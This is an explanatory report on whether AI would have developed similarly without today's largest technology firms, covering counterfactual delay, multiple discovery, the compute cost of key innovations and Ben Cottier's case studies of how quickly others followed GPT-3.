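# Would AI have developed the same way without today's largest technology firms?

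## What would it mean for AI to develop without today's largest firms?

Most of the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, come from a few very large companies or from laboratories that depend on those companies for money and computing power. Universities now build few leading systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia.

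Whether AI would have reached a similar state without these companies depends on how replaceable they were. A company is replaceable to the degree that the same outcome would have occurred without it, at a similar time and in a similar form. People who want to pause AI development, regulate it, break up its largest companies or choose an employer in the field all rely on some answer, often without stating it. Because nobody can observe a world without these companies, any answer is an estimate, and it depends heavily on which companies one removes, when, and what one counts as the same outcome.

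### The firms and their roles

A firm's market value is a poor guide to its importance to AI's development. Apple was the most valuable American company on 20 November 2026, at $5.08 trillion, according to CNA's *Nvidia's share slide knocks it below Alphabet in valuation*, yet investors see it as less exposed to AI than Microsoft, Nvidia or Google's parent Alphabet. Sorting the firms by what they supply is more useful.

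The hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle) are the largest owners of the data centres behind cloud services and big online products. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that they held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Except for Meta, which has no cloud business, they rent part of this capacity to other companies. They also use it for their own AI laboratories and for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these uses is the largest.

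Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of global AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip for both Nvidia and its rivals. Analysts also use Nvidia's H100 chip to add up the capacity of different hardware, with one "H100-equivalent" equal to the capacity of one H100.

Frontier developers train models at or near the highest current capability. The American ones with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) points out that the term also covers developers with fewer chips but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese laboratories.

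OpenAI and Anthropic are awkward cases because both began small and have since become very large. OpenAI dates from 2015, and Microsoft became its main backer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI over safety concerns. They quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars and launched the Claude models in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It closed its first day of trading in November 2026 with a market value of about $1.3 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as The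 Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports.

Yet both companies own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds also brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The same three companies hold shares in Anthropic and build rival models. Anthropic's dependence on them may lessen somewhat, since it has told investors that it is moving toward dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports.

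The scenario depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic count among the "largest firms". If they do, it excludes them along with Google and Microsoft, and the candidates to replace them are Chinese developers, smaller companies, universities and states. If they count as small laboratories, they look like the best available evidence that the largest firms are replaceable, since a new team with no data centres of its own reached the frontier in a few years.

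That evidence covers only part of what the largest firms do, though. Anthropic's rise suggests that a new team can do the work of Google's research laboratory. But Anthropic relied on chips rented from hyperscalers and on their investment, so its rise is weak evidence that anyone could have replaced Google or Amazon as a scource of computing power and capital. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic count among the removed firms depends on when the imagined history departs from the real one. If it departs in the early 2010s, neither company exists yet, and it is an open question whether anyone would have founded and funded them. If it departs today, both are plainly among the largest firms.

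### How developers train a large language model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which produce text, computer code and other output by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Training starts from random weights. The network receives a passage of text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. In the second stage,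 post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples, human ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results software can check, such as mathematics problems.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per weight per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ operations. The developers of several of the largest recent models no longer publish the numbers needed for this calculation. For those models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware and how the developer used it or, if it can't do that, from the model's test scores.

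Why would anyone spend so much on arithmetic? The reason lies in scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model's error falls predictably as its size, data and training compute grow. In simplified form:

error ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of smaller models. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. Those are small gains at a steep price. But a developer can forecast them before paying for the large run, and that makes a very large bet easier to justify. (The forecast concerns prediction error. Which practical skills will come with a lower error is much harder to foresee.)

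A scale-driven system is one whose capability comes mainly from applying large amounts of compute and data to a general method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Since early 2025, though, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

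How easily others could replace a developer also depends on whether it publishes its model's weights. If it does, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. Otherwise, outsiders can only send the model requests over the internet, though a rival can still collect the answers and train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. Distillation is cheap, but it needs a stronger model to copy from, so by itself it cannot produce a model that surpasses the best existing ones. If the leading firms had never existed, rivals would not have had those firms' models to copy from.

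### Three ways to remove a firm

One-firm removal takes away a single large firm or laboratory and leaves the others with their chips, staff and commercial reasons to compete, so the missing firm is easiest to replace in this scenario. The difficulty still varies by firm. Removing Meta would take away a laboratory and a large buyer of chips, while removing Google would take away a laboratory, a cloud provider, a designer of AI chips and one of Anthropic's main suppliers and investors. Removing Nvidia would disrupt almost every developer at the same time, and how soon they recovered would depend on how fast another chip designer could replace it.

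In the early removal scenario, none of the largest technology firms invests heavily in AI from the early 2010s on. Universities still exist, as do graphics chips, which people bought for video games long before they used them to train language models. The scenario removes a decade of corporate research, salaries and data centres, along with everything that others later built on them. Someone can consistently believe that the firms together mattered enormously even if no single one mattered much.

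In the present-removal scenario, today's largest firms stop operating now, but their published work, former staff and chips remain. Their successors would already know that large models work and roughly how to build them, and could download open-weight models immediately. They would not automatically get the closed weights or unpublished methods, and somebody would have to buy the data centres and pay for the electricity. Someone who thinks early removal would have delayed the field by many years may still expect only a short interruption here, because the lessons that were expensive to learn are already public.

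### Measuring the delay

The usual way to put a number on all this is the counterfactual delay, which is how much later an outcome would have arrived without the actor:

D = T(without) − T(with)

T(with) is the date the outcome arrives with the actor present, T(without) is the date it arrives with the actor absent, and D is T(without) minus T(with). If D is zero, the actor is fully replaceable as far as timing goes. If the outcome never arrives without the actor, D is infinite. D can be negative if the actor was holding people or chips that others would have used better.

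In an invented case, firm A builds a system in January 2023, firm B builds an equal one in May 2023, and C, a consortium of universities, does so in January 2026. The example assumes for now that none of them influences the others. Without A, the system arrives in May 2023, so D is 4 months. Without B, it still arrives in January 2023, so D is 0. Without both, it arrives in January 2026, so D is 36 months, nine times the sum of the two separate delays. Each firm is replaceable because the other is there, so findings about one-firm removal cannot be added together to answer the question about early removal.

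A, B and C may also influence each other. Perhaps B finished in May only because A had shown that the method worked, and would otherwise have finished in January 2024. D for A would then be 12 months. Or perhaps A had hired engineers whom B wanted, and with them B would have finished in March 2023. D would then be 2 months. An observer would measure the same 4-month lag between A and B in both cases. The consortium's date is just as unreliable. If C trained on chips that orders from A and B had made cheap, then removing A and B early might delay its success from 2026 to 2031, and D would be 8 years.

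Present removal also makes D harder to estimate. For a system that somebody might build in 2029, both T(with) and T(without) are forecasts, and an error in either affects D. If the system already exists, T(with) is a recorded date and only T(without) needs estimating.

The speed of replacement also determines what a firm achieves by holding back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a developer that keeps an open-weight release back for a time τ so that defenders can prepare. Protections arrive at random at an average rate μ, and substitutes that an attacker could use instead arrive at an average rate λ. The probability that the protections are in place before either a substitute appears or the waiting period ends is:

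P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

As an example with invented numbers, if the developer waits one year and protections take six months on average, P is about 73% when a substitute takes two years on average and about 14% when it takes one month. In the model, the best length of wait shrinks to zero as substitutes arrive faster, provided that waiting has some drawback. The formula assumes that the two arrival times are independent, so it doesn't cover cases where the same event speeds up or slows down both. The hard part is finding λ for a real firm, and the formula can't be used to do that.

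### The same outcome in what respect?

The claim that "AI would have happened anyway" can be true in one respect and false in another. In its weakest form, it means that a system of a certain ability would have appeared eventually, even if twenty years later. But people often care about when it would have appeared, because laws, institutions and safety research take time to develop.

AI might also have taken a different form. Other builders might have reached similar abilities with smaller and more specialised models, published their models' weights, or sold the technology to hospitals and factories before anyone offered a chatbot to the public. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models in 2025 through a paid or controlled online interface, and withheld the training code of 80. Those practices suit companies with a product to protect. A public laboratory could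 have had the same technical success without adopting them.

The last respect is precaution. The safety gap is the difference between the precautions a developer takes and those its systems' capabilities call for. A replacement that arrives in the same month with an equally capable model may still test it less, or more. For example, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed about how to develop AI safely, and went on to build the same general kind of system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that risk management in AI remains largely voluntary, so precautions may well depend more on particular people and firms than capabilities do.

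### What can count as evidence

With no second history to look at, researchers have to work from traces in this one:

- Independent discoveries, where two groups reach the same idea without contact, show that an idea was within reach of more than one group. They are weaker evidence about who would have paid to develop it.
- Lags between a leader and its followers show how fast others catch up when there is a leader to learn from, which may be much faster than they would have got there alone.
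- Ownership of inputs such as chips and data centres shows who was able to build a system at a given date. Who would have bought those inputs in the owners' absence is a further question.
- Moves of staff, like the departure that produced Anthropic, show that know-how travels with people. They leave open whether those people would have acquired it without their first employer.
- Failed attempts by others, who had the idea and perhaps the will, show which input was missing, provided that one can tell a lack of means from a lack of skill or luck.

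## Would the key technical ideas have been found elsewhere?

Most of the ideas behind today's language models would probably have been found elsewhere. Similar versions of nearly all of them appeared in more than one place, often within a year or two, and some of the most important came from university groups with one or two graphics cards. It is much less clear how long the remaining ideas would have taken to find, and whether the people who found them would have recognized their importance.

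### How often people discover the same thing twice

Multiple discovery means that two or more people or groups reach the same idea independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both worked out evolution by natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on a single inventor. One of their examples is the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently (Kelly 2010). Once trains and electric motors both existed, it is hard to imagine nobody combining them.

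The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, the discoveries that need explaining are those with only one discoverer. Many of them might have had a second if the first had been slower to publish.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a similar case for technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). At least eight people developed steamboats, Robert Fulton among them, and Edison improved a light bulb that others had already built. Lemley argues that inventors share the same stock of knowledge and respond to the same changes in demand and prices. If batteries suddenly become cheap, many people can build the same portable device at once. Howells and Katznelson replied in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog,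 2011) that the patents and court decisions do not support him. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same invention. Almost every invention has several inventors if it is described as loosely as "a steam engine", but almost none still do once the description is precise enough.

A more basic problem with lists of simultaneous discoveries is that they leave out every idea that only one person had, so we cannot tell from them how common simultaneous discovery is. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects studies that try to cover ideas more evenly, and their figures are far lower. In structural biology, for instance, teams deposit protein structures in a shared database before they publish, so researchers can see who was working on what. Only 2.9% of the proteins had independent discoverers. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies a similar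 figure, about 2.5% per project.

Clancy turns these rates into a rough estimate of how long an abandoned idea would wait for someone else. If p is the chance in any one year that another person publishes it, then:

P(nobody publishes it within n years) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2% to 3%, the chance that nobody has published the idea after twenty years is 54% to 67%. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If p is 10% for an important idea, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%. Replacement would still be slow, with a median wait of between six and seven years. For the median to be one year, p would have to be 50%. None of the studies that Clancy reviews estimates p for machine learning. The formula also assumes that p stays constant, which is doubtful in a field growing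 this quickly.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter avoided the bias in the old lists by starting with about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looking for rivals to each. He found another plausible description or attempt for 105 of them, and a second success or near-success for 72. So major inventions have far more redundancy than the average scientific paper, although Potter found no rival for 85 of the 190. His count also includes bare ideas. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own, but he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time.

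The Cold War is closer to a second history, because it partly isolated two large communities of mathematicians from each other for decades. Clancy retells how Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a great deal of work on such problems. Whole subfields had flourished on one side and stayed small on the other, yet it isn't obvious that this did much harm to American mathematics as a whole. Clancy concludes that the main line of knowledge is fairly robust but its branches are not. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

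Merton himself points out, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. If fewer people work on a problem, a discovery that looked inevitable may no longer be, at least for a while. Had the largest firms been removed early, fewer people would have been paid to work on neural networks, so there would probably have been fewer near-simultaneous discoveries than there were in the 2010s.

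### Where the main ideas came from

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton developed AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the modern boom in neural networks, at the University of Toronto in 2012. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards for five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that applies the same small filters to every part of a picture and that researchers had used since the 1980s. A group at the Swiss institute IDSIA had also trained such networks on graphics cards and won a traffic-sign recognition contest with them in 2011. Without the Toronto group, the breakthrough might have come a year or two later. Both groups relied on ordinary Nvidia cards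 made for video games.

Attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, also came from a university. In 2014, neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working in Montreal, removed the need for this compression. For each word of the translation, their network calculated a weight for every word of the original sentence and used the weighted average. They trained a model for about five days on a single graphics card. Alex Graves had used a related mechanism in Toronto in 2013 to generate handwriting, and the Montreal paper cites him, so the Montreal work was not fully independent of his. Google DeepMind published its Neural Turing Machine, which looks up stored information with similar weights, about a month after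 the Montreal paper.

The Transformer is the best candidate for an idea that needed a large firm. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in June 2017 under the title *Attention Is All You Need*. Most earlier language models were recurrent, meaning that they processed a sentence one word at a time. The Transformer drops this step and lets every word draw on every other word through attention:

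output for word i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, q, k and v. How closely one word's q matches another word's k determines the weight given to the other word's v, and the weights for each word add up to 1. The output for each word is the weighted sum of the v lists. During training, the network doesn't need to finish one word's calculation before starting the next, so a chip can process a whole passage in parallel.

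Most of the transformer's parts already existed. In 2016, Jianpeng Cheng and colleagues at Edinburgh had applied attention among the words of a single sentence. A month before Google's paper, a team at Facebook had replaced recurrence with convolutions while keeping attention for translation. There is no well-known independent version of the complete design, but someone would probably have assembled it, given how many people were working on faster translation. If only Google is missing, Facebook's team is the obvious candidate. In the early-removal scenario, Facebook's team is missing too, so the estimate must rest on university groups.

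Scaling laws are a clearer case of multiple discovery. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported in December 2017 that error falls as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT published a formula covering both data and model size in 2019. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI added training compute in January 2020 and worked out how to divide a given budget between a larger model and more data, a few months before GPT-3. Three groups on two continents, one of them at a university, had found much the same regularity in just over two years. (Baidu's researchers worked partly in California, so the distance between the groups was smaller than it looks.)

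Learning from human preferences, which developers use to make models more helpful, also has academic roots. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas had trained software from human feedback by 2009, and Riad Akrour and colleagues in France trained it from comparisons in 2011. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which behaviour they preferred. A separate network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the system. The earlier academic researchers lacked a language model good enough to be worth training this way.

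Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the most recent of these ideas and the hardest to judge. A model writes out long attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts that reach a correct answer more likely. OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024 without publishing the method. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, described reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers that November, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published full methods in January 2025. DeepSeek had already published its main training algorithm in February 2024, so it was not simply copying o1. Still, o1 had shown that the approach could work, so the gap of a few months may understate how long the others would have needed on their own. DeepSeek later reported that it used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for this stage, starting from a large model it had already trained, which is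 far more hardware than the two gaming cards used to train AlexNet.

### What the ideas cost to develop

The shift from AlexNet to o1 could mean that these ideas got more expensive in general, or it could just reflect a handful of famous examples. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) has the best data on this. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two strong open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He included ideas that had only inspired a change, if the developers cited them.

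For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). One H100 chip runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s. The two measures can differ a lot. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, and most of these were faster ways of carrying out the same mathematics. Researchers can check that such a method gives the same answer without training a whole model, but they may need hundreds of chips to show that it is faster at that scale.

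Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, including the experiments in which its inventors removed or changed parts of the design to see what mattered. They trained every model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 could repeat all of this in about 11 hours at full speed, or a day or two in practice, since chips rarely run near full speed. A well-equipped university laboratory could therefore have invented the Transformer, even if it could not have built the systems that made it famous. Training GPT-3, for example, used more than 7,000 times as many operations as all the work on the original Transformer.

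Barnett asked whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute. He found that about half of the innovations would have been possible if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or at eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. His figures also suggest that many organisations could have afforded the experiments behind about half of the innovations.

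But the half of the innovations that needed little compute are mostly the older ones. Excluding innovations that took negligible operations, compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity by 2.14. The computing power that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the real cost of a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. Of the eight innovations from 2024 in the appendix, the one that needed the least compute took 2.8 × 10²¹ operations, somewhat more than GPT-2's training, and each of the others took over 6 × 10²². If the trends continue, Barnett expects a typical innovation in 2028 to need 10²⁴ operations, around three times GPT-3's training compute, and about 1,000 H100s.

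The result for eight H100s is also less certain than the result for GPT-2's compute. Barnett could not find a hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, and nine of those 13 used more than 6 × 10²² operations. The missing figures are therefore disproportionately for innovations that probably needed a lot of hardware.

### Who published them

Barnett labels each innovation as industrial or academic. This report's own count from his appendix gives 29 from industry and seven from academia:

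| Type of innovation | Industry | Academia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model design | 7 | 1 |
| Data and splitting text into tokens | 2 | 2 |
| Efficiency | 5 | 2 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 |
| Training across many chips | 8 | 1 |
| Training method | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The academic entries include important ideas such as byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into reusable pieces, and FlashAttention, which computes attention with less traffic to and from a chip's memory. Universities are weakest in training across many chips, as expected, since they rarely have many chips. The one academic entry in that row used hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s.

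Industry is much broader than the largest technology firms, though. By this report's count, based on the papers' main affiliations, 19 of the 29 industrial innovations came from Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. DeepSeek produced five, OpenAI one, and four other companies one each. Researchers at one of those four, Zhuiyi in Shenzhen, devised the method that both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use to represent word order. Of all 36 innovations, 17, or nearly half, came from outside the four giants.

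That share depends on which models are chosen. Developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and Barnett notes that DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. A list drawn from a model built at a university would include more academic work. More importantly, the count records who published each idea first while these firms employed many of the best researchers, so it can't show how many of the 19 ideas those researchers, or others, would have published without the firms.

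### Cheap to test, but would anyone have tried?

The work cost little, but that does not mean anyone could have done it. Barnett's figures leave out several obstacles, some more important than others.

A published paper usually leaves out failed experiments, so the compute it reports is a lower bound on what the researchers used. This hardly matters for the Transformer, because Google could have used 40 times as much compute on failed versions and the total would still have been below GPT-2's training compute. It matters more for innovations that only just fit under the cap, such as GPipe, Google's method for splitting a network across chips, at 1.85 × 10²¹ operations. On the other hand, researchers with ample compute have little reason to be frugal, and Barnett points out that they might have reached the same results with less.

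Validation at scale seems to deserve more weight. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out costs money. Barnett's appendix lists fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, twice because OpenAI introduced it and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10²² operations on its own validation. Small tests can also make an idea look less useful than it is. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, so a laboratory that could afford only small tests might have judged it a modest improvement in translation and dropped it. Without the large firms, universities might have published many of the same ideas but had no quick way to tell which ones to build on.

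Barnett could study only open models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret and often work at larger scales, so their unpublished ideas may have taken more compute to develop than the ones on his list. He also left out post-training, which includes learning from human preferences and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Post-training used much less compute than pre-training when most of the listed innovations appeared, but its role has grown, so the list is least informative about the most recent progress.

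Even when an experiment is cheap and valuable, someone has to think it worth running. Thousands of laboratories could have bought two gaming cards in 2012, but very few used them to train large neural networks, because most computer vision specialists expected other methods to win. Clancy considers this kind of idea fragile. Potter's evidence is somewhat more reassuring, since his list includes both inventions that people recognised at once and others they appreciated only later, and rivals were common overall. However, he did not compare the two groups, and he regards this as weak evidence.

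Researchers without access to large clusters would also have worked on different problems. Barnett expects scarce hardware to lead researchers to run smaller experiments, abandon them sooner, and develop methods that suit smaller systems. Eight of the 29 industrial innovations in his list concern training across many chips, and people without many chips would have had little reason to look for them. They might instead have found ways to get more out of one machine, including some that the real field may have overlooked because it had plenty of hardware.

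## Who first bet on scale, and how soon would others have done so?

OpenAI made the first very large bet on scale with GPT-3, which it published in May 2020. If it had not, someone else would probably have built a similar model within about two years, and possibly within a few months. The main ideas were already public, including the Transformer and the scaling laws. OpenAI's contribution was deciding to train a language model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type, before anyone knew what such a model could do.

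### Ben Cottier's case studies

Much of what we know about how quickly others followed comes from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which includes case studies of nine models, GPT-3 among them. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the question that year, mostly during a fellowship at the think tank Rethink Priorities. He worked mainly from public sources and interviewed or emailed about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

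Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its weights for every token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine models qualify. Besides multiple discovery, he distinguishes three ways in which a developer can come to have such a model:

- Open publication: the original developer makes the model available to others.
- Replication: another developer trains the same design from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's test scores.
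- Incremental research: another developer changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better model.

Only multiple discovery shows directly that the first developer was replaceable. In the other three cases, the follower had the leader's help, even if it was only the news that the method works.

The numbers below are rough. Many of the estimates span a factor of ten, and Cottier warns that his database is incomplete and does not always use the most reliable sources.

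### Who followed, and when

DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory at the time, finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Gopher had 280 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion and did better on most tests. Meta's OPT-175B, published in May 2022, was the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, and came 23 months after the original. The table gives Cottier's estimates for Gopher, OPT-175B and the main models in between.

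| Model | Developer | Training finished (approx.) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | June 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | July 2021 | Probably as good |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | September 2021 | Probably as good |
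| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, volunteers | January 2022 | Worse |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar |

The observed lags depend a lot on which dates are compared. DeepMind's seven-month lag runs from OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training. But OpenAI didn't publish GPT-3 until some time after training it. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that the training finished in October 2019, which would make the lag between the ends of the two training runs 14 months. DeepMind then waited a year to publish Gopher, so the lag between the two publications is about 18 months.

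A faithful copy of GPT-3 would probably have taken longer than the 23 months for OPT-175B. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely much less capable than GPT-3 overall, even though it had come within about 2% on the 14 tests that both developers reported.

All of these developers knew about GPT-3 while building their own models, so we cannot infer from their dates when they would have built them without it. Cottier thinks multiple discovery played no significant part. A company could train such a model in well under a year, yet nobody announced one until Naver did in May 2021, which suggests most of these projects began after GPT-3 came out. DeepMind is a partial exception. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3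 then "did add an organizational push".

### What held the others back

Cottier ranks computing power as the main obstacle, followed by expertise in training very large models. Data and algorithms were minor obstacles because text was cheap to collect and most of the methods were public.

Rethink Priorities puts the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million). With failed runs and preliminary experiments, the total comes to about $49 million. By 2022 Meta could train OPT-175B for $1.7 million, or $6 million in total. Most of the saving came from better hardware, because Nvidia's A100 chip could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 chips that OpenAI had used. Meta also needed a smaller core team, with 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25.

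This fall in price limits how long a delay could plausibly have lasted. A company that would not risk $12 million on the idea in 2020 might still have risked $1.7 million two years later. But this assumes Nvidia would have improved its chips on the same schedule, which is reasonable if only OpenAI is missing and much less so if none of the big buyers of AI chips exist.

Money and skill can partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimates that with a total of $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 by 2022. With $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training billion-weight models could have done it, because the larger budget would have covered more mistakes. He also estimates that projects spent, on average, 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. That ratio understates the difficulty of hiring, because salaries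 don't reflect how few people had the skills.

Cottier ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that helped the followers most, then donated computing power and free software for training large models. The publicity came mostly from users. OpenAI had deliberately written a dull paper, and public interest stayed low for seven or eight weeks, until people with early access began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working computer code.

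### How early was GPT-3?

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected just before its release, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. He averaged three estimates to get this figure.

For the first, he extended five trend lines in Epoch AI's data on the training compute of earlier models until they reached GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations. They reached that level between 9 and 75 months after GPT-3's publication, and his weighted average is about 25 months. The 75-month figure comes from a short and very noisy trend, which has a weight of only 10% but contributes 7.5 of the 25 months.

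The second estimate accounts for record-setting models, which always lie above the average trend. Models with ten times the compute that the trend predicted were common, so Cottier calculated when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute and got July 2020, two months after GPT-3 appeared.

The third comes from one researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who told Cottier that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction "about a year earlier" than they would otherwise have gone. Cottier counted this as 12 months.

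He gave the three estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The estimates behind this average differ widely. Cottier trusts the second one most, and it implies that GPT-3 was hardly early. The third rests on a single offhand remark. If we drop the noisy 75-month trend from the first estimate, the average falls to about 9 months.

The interval is also too narrow. Cottier allowed 10 months either way for each estimate and combined them as though their errors were independent:

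√((0.3 × 10)² + (0.5 × 10)² + (0.2 × 10)²) ≈ 6 months

But the first two use the same data, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction, as he acknowledges. If all three errors moved together, the range would be 1 to 21 months. The estimate he trusts most, 2 months, is outside his published interval but inside this wider one.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would measure how surprising GPT-3's timing was, which is not quite the same as how much later others would have built a similar model. A trend can show when somebody would normally have spent this much compute on a language model, but not whether that model would have been like GPT-3.

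Cottier therefore estimates the delay separately. He thinks that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken six months (90% interval 1 to 18) to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. He reached this figure by shortening the 11 months, partly because a former Google engineer did not find GPT-3 surprising and partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018. Because he adjusted the first figure by judgement to get the second, the two should not count as separate evidence.

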